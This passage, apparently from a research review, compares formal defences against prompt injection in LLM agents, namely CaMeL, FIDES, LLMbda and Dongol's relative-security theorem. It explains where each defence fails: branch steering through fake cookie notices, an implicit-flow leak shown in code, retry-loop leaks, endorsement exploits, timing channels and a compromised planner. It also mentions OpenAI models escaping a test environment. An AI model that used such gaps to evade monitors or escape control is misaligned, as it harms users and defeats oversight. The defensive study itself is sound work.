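Part of the cost comes from the model's difficulty with variables. With o1, a stronger model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

### A plan fixed in advance

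In CaMeL, a design by Debenedetti and colleagues, a planning model turns the user's request into a program before the agent reads any untrusted data. A separate model reads that data and returns values to the program, but it can't call tools. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from and checks a policy before each tool call.

Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) report in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. No attack within CaMeL's threat model succeeded. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many tokens.

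Fixing the plan prevents untrusted data from adding new steps, but the data can still determine which branch the program takes. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) call this branch steering in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*. They adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen, and kept up to 57% of the performance of frontier models. The plans for such tasks averaged about 40 branches, compared with about 4 in AgentDojo. They typically included a branch for closing cookie notices, so an attacker could put a fake notice in an advertisement and get the agent to click it. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends the fixed plan to teams of agents, where branch steering remains possible.

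On a robot, the plan might be to drive at full speed if the route is clear and wait otherwise. A forged image showing a clear route could then make the robot drive at full speed without adding a step to the plan.

CaMeL has no non-interference theorem. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found leaks in its tracking, including one that researchers have known about since the 1970s. In this version, the balance is secret and the email goes to an attacker:

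```
tmp := true
rich := true
if balance > limit then tmp := false
if tmp then rich := false
if rich then send_email("rich")
```

CaMeL labels a variable secret if the program changes it inside a branch that depends on a secret. When the balance is above the limit, the program sets tmp to false and CaMeL labels it secret. The program then skips the next assignment, so rich stays true and public, and the program sends the email. Otherwise, tmp stays true, rich becomes false and the program doesn't send the email. The attacker therefore learns whether the balance is above the limit. The tracking misses this leak because it follows only the current run, and the leak depends on an assignment that happens only in the other run.

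CaMeL has another leak outside the interpreter. An ordinary Python loop restarts failed runs, and CaMeL does not track information through this loop. Whether the policy blocked a run can reveal one bit about a secret, so an attacker who can cause repeated runs can extract the whole secret.

### Theorems that compare runs

Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language for agents, LLMbda, and proved a form of probabilistic non-interference for every program in it. Programs can't reassign variables, but they can add to a conversation with the model. A program that tries to add to a public conversation inside a secret branch stops with an error.

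For the theorem, take two starting states that look the same to an observer. Let μ and ν give the probability of each result the observer might see at the end. These probabilities may add up to less than 1, because some runs never finish. The theorem guarantees a third set of probabilities, ω, that also adds up to at most 1 and satisfies

μ(q) ≤ ω(q) and ν(q) ≤ ω(q)

for every result q. In other words, μ and ν could become equal if more runs finished. If at least 99% of runs finish from each starting state, no result can be more than one percentage point likelier from one state than from the other. But a run that the policy stops counts as unfinished, so untrusted data may still be able to halt a program. For a safety controller, this is the same gap that an endless loop leaves in termination-insensitive non-interference.

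The proof assistant Lean checked the theorem. The interpreter in the theorem is also the program that calls the language model, so a mismatch between the proof and the running code is much less likely.

Garby and colleagues tested an agent written in LLMbda on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, with three runs of each. Using GPT-5.2 and no attacks, it completed 75% of the runs. CaMeL completed 67% with its policy checks off and 37.5% with them on. (The earlier figure of 77% for CaMeL came from a different model and a wider range of tasks.)

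Across three models, 2 of 1,296 attacks on the LLMbda agent succeeded. In about two-thirds of the combinations of task and attack, the attack needed actions that would never appear in a plan for the user's task, so fixing the plan in advance was generally enough to stop it. Without policy checks, CaMeL still failed twice in this group. The user had asked it to follow the instructions in a file, and the planning model wrote a program that could carry out an instruction for any tool, so the file's contents could determine every action even though the plan was fixed.

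The two successful attacks on the LLMbda agent exploited endorsement. The task was to read a file and make the payment specified in it, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. The agent's plan endorsed those contents because the task required it. Banning endorsement blocked this attack but reduced completed runs from 36 to 30 of 48 with one model and from 31 to 26 with another.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) avoids writing an exception for each task by comparing the agent with a reference agent that runs the same plan under the same monitor but never obeys untrusted text. The real agent is "relatively secure" if an attacker can't use it to distinguish any two secrets that the reference agent keeps indistinguishable. If the task is to send the user's calendar to anyone who requests a meeting, an injected request for the calendar adds no new leak,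 but an injected request for a password reset code does.

Dongol proved in Isabelle that an agent is relatively secure if, before it receives its first untrusted text, the monitor permanently withdraws every tool an attacker could misuse. The theorem covers an attacker who sees the contents and order of messages but not their timing.

Other defences in this framework can leak information through timing. Suppose the user approves the exact wording of one reply, but the agent reads an attacker's instruction to send a secret instead. The monitor allows this only if the secret matches the approved reply, and the reply then goes out one step early. The same message is sent either way, but its timing reveals whether the secret matched.

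Dongol's theorem assumes that each injection is a single tool call and that the model obeys injections on a schedule fixed in advance. It therefore doesn't cover the AI component assumed here, which may time its actions based on a secret or on the monitor's responses.

### Does a more capable AI weaken the guarantee?

The designs depend on different things and leave out different channels:

| Design | What the theorem compares | What people must get right | What it leaves out |
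|---|---|---|---|
| Moon and Varshney | Nothing: each run stands alone | Policy, interface, Dafny and its compiler | Timing, side channels, concurrency, hardware |
| Wang and colleagues | Nothing: each command stands alone | Rules, module, operating system, trusted platform | Physical attacks, timing |
| FIDES | Two sets of data under the same tool calls | Labels, policies, planning loop | Choice of tool calls, timing |
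| CaMeL | No theorem | Planner, interpreter, policies | Choice of branch, the retry loop |
| LLMbda | Pairs of runs | Labels, checks in the tools, endorsements | Unfinished runs, tools outside the program |
| Dongol | Pairs of runs, set against a reference agent | Plan, monitor, trusted inputs | Harmful actions that leak nothing, models that adapt |

The best argument for these designs is that a theorem covering every sequence of actions covers an attacker's hundredth attempt as well as the first. Narisetty and colleagues cite tests of an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, in which attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt and 63% with a hundred. Moon and Varshney add that the match between a specification and its code doesn't worsen as models improve, and that engineers can fix any mismatch they find.

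But a more capable AI is better at finding whatever the theorem leaves out, such as the kind of software flaw that let OpenAI's models escape their test environment. An accident would therefore be more likely, even though the proof would still be valid.

Labels are a weak point because people or ordinary software have to assign them. Narisetty and colleagues point out that a user who pastes in an attacker's text makes it trusted, and that FIDES as deployed treats unlabelled data as trusted. Detailed rules for each tool can express more than labels, but *SPA* (2026) notes that the guarantee then depends on every rule being correct and complete.

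Benchmarks give limited reassurance because they mostly contain attacks written before the defence existed. Narisetty and colleagues cite a study of twelve earlier defences, which relied on the model or on filters. Attacks designed for each defence broke most of them more than 90% of the time. Narisetty and colleagues tried an attack designed for Progent, which checks every tool call against fixed rules. The attack succeeded 2.6% of the time, compared with 4.2% for standard attacks on Progent and 25.8% for standard attacks when Progent was not in use. This is encouraging, but they used only one small model and one attack template.

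FIDES and CaMeL also trust the planning model and guard against the text it might read. If the AI component is the adversary, fixing the plan in advance gives no protection, because the adversary writes the plan. Only the checks on tool calls remain. Garby and colleagues show that those checks hold even against a fully compromised planner, as long as its plan contains no endorsements. Their agent may write endorsements into its plans, which would let a compromised planner approve anything. On a robot, only the gate's trusted code should be able to endorse data.
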